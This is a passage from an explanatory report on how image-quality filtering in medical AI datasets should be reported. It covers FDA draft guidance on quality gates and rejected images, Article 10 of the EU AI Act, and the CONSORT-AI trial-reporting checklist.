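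Reweighting corrects the size of each group but not how the images in it were chosen. If the developer finds damaged scans by searching radiologists' reports for the word "motion", the group will probably contain the worst cases, since radiologists may not mention mild motion. A program that checks image quality has a similar weakness, as AutoQC did with scratched X-rays. It is safer to have people check a random sample of the images the program passed and add any damaged ones they find, weighted by how many such images they represent.

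### What a report should state

Much of the confusion in the published results comes from missing details. A report needs only a few lines to supply them, as in this example of a brain-scan model:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The filter's rule | Deleted scans that two raters both graded as having severe motion, with the cut-off fixed before training |
| Where the developer applied it | Training set only |
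| How many images it removed | 100 of 1,000 |
| Whose images it removed | 30 of 100 from patients with a tremor and 70 of 900 from others, with counts by hospital, scanner, age and diagnosis |
| Training runs | Ten per training set, with the average and standard deviation |
| Results by quality | Sensitivity of 14 of 30 on damaged scans (95% interval 29% to 65%), with the same details for clean scans |
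| Results with refused images counted | Of 100 diseased patients, 72 found, 8 missed and 20 refused |

The counts should include images that dropped out before the filter ran, for example because nobody could label them. Developers should also report any selection they know others have made. Someone who trains a land-cover model on BigEarthNet may delete no images, but should still report that the dataset's creators chose scenes with less than 1% cloud. Counts for combinations of traits, such as boys with low cognitive scores, are also useful.

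### What the FDA recommends

The FDA accepts that cleaning development data may be important for good training results, and gives the removal of incorrect, duplicate or incomplete data as examples. Its examples don't include motion or blur, but the company should describe any quality criteria and exclusions it used. Test data, however, should only be processed in ways that represent what the model will meet in use. A company could therefore leave blurred images out of the test if the finished device also rejects them, but not just because they lower the score.

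The draft also recommends that companies explain and justify differences between their training and validation data. (The FDA uses "validation" for the final test of the device, not for the images a developer uses to make choices during training.) A company that filters only its training set would have to account for the mismatch, but the FDA doesn't ask it to train a second model without the filter. The agency reviews whether the finished device works safely, so a company can pass without finding out whether keeping the damaged images would have improved the device.

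The FDA's advice on quality gates describes two hypothetical phone-based devices for detecting skin disease, A and B, which use the same diagnostic model. A rejects more images than B and gets better results on the rest, perhaps because some of the images it rejects are good but difficult. The FDA recommends reporting the share of images rejected and recalculating the results as if the model had got every rejected image wrong.

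The FDA gives no figures, but a hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that out of 1,000 images, device A rejects 200 and is right on 760 of the other 800, while device B rejects 50 and is right on 855 of the other 950. Their accuracy on accepted images is 95% and 90%. If every rejected image counts as wrong, A's accuracy falls to 76% and B's to 85.5%. Counting rejections this way is harsh if staff can retake a poor photograph in 30 seconds, so a report should also state what happened to the people whose images were rejected.

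The FDA recommends reporting subgroup results by site, equipment and other factors that may affect performance, but it doesn't name image quality as one of them. Unless the company makes a specific claim about a subgroup, the test needs only a "reasonable" number of patients from it, not necessarily enough to support firm conclusions. A test with 30 damaged, diseased images might meet that standard and still have a margin of error of ±18 percentage points.

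The FDA issued the guidance as a draft in January 2025, and even a final version would not be binding. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalizing it is one of the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026.

### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for the data used to develop AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and representative enough for what the system is meant to do. As far as possible, the data must also be complete and "free of errors" for that purpose.

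Those requirements can conflict, because deleting damaged images may remove errors but also makes the data less representative. The conflict is smaller if "errors" means only wrong labels and corrupted records. A blurred scan with a label from a biopsy is then an accurate example of what the hospital produces, and deleting it removes no error. But Article 10 doesn't define "errors", so a developer could argue that a badly blurred image is itself one.

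Other parts of the article favor keeping such images when they are common in use. The data must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioral or functional setting where people will use the system, as far as the system's purpose requires. For a screening tool, that setting could include poorly lit clinics and old cameras. Developers must also manage how they clean data, check for biases that could affect health or lead to illegal discrimination, and identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance. A filter that removed 30% of the scans from patients with a tremor would be relevant to all three duties.

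Under Article 10, developers may meet the quality criteria with a single dataset or a combination of datasets, which could weaken the case against filtering. This clearly helps a developer who combines scans from several hospitals, but someone might also argue that an unfiltered test set makes up for a filtered training set. The text doesn't settle the point, but this would be a poor reading in practice because a model can't learn from images in the test set. Article 10 also doesn't limit how many images a developer may delete, and doesn't require results by image quality, a comparison with an unfiltered model or a count of refused images.

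These duties don't apply yet. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in listed areas, and on August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, medical devices are in the later group, and the Commission can limit AI Act requirements that duplicate the rules for devices. The National Law Review reported that both dates come from an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026.

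Article 10 may never apply directly to medical devices. According to Osborne Clarke, another law firm, a separate Commission proposal to reform EU device law would stop the AI Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to these devices. A developer of medical AI therefore can't be sure that Article 10 will govern its training data in 2028.

### What CONSORT-AI covers

CONSORT-AI is a checklist for reporting randomized trials of AI tools in medicine. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* explains that CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the standard checklist for such trials, including one on how the investigators handled poor-quality or missing input data. For example, the report of a trial of an eye-screening tool should make clear whether staff retook a blurred photograph, sent the patient to a specialist or ran the model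 anyway.

Trial reports should also give the entry criteria for images separately from those for patients. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions* gives the example of a tool that diagnoses arthritis from knee X-rays. A trial might accept patients of any age but only sharp X-rays, and readers need to know this to judge whether the tool works outside ideal conditions.

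These items concern the images in the trial, not those the developer used for training. A report could follow them fully without mentioning that the developer had removed every blurred X-ray from the training data. The checklist also doesn't cover most comparisons between filtered and unfiltered models, because they aren't randomized trials.

Even where CONSORT-AI does apply, investigators may not follow it. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, a 2026 review of generative AI trials in medicine, found that none of the trials reported how investigators handled poor-quality or missing inputs. The review attributes some reporting gaps to investigators not following the checklist and others to the checklist fitting generative AI poorly. The finding about inputs may not hold for trials of image-reading tools, where a poor input is easier to recognize.
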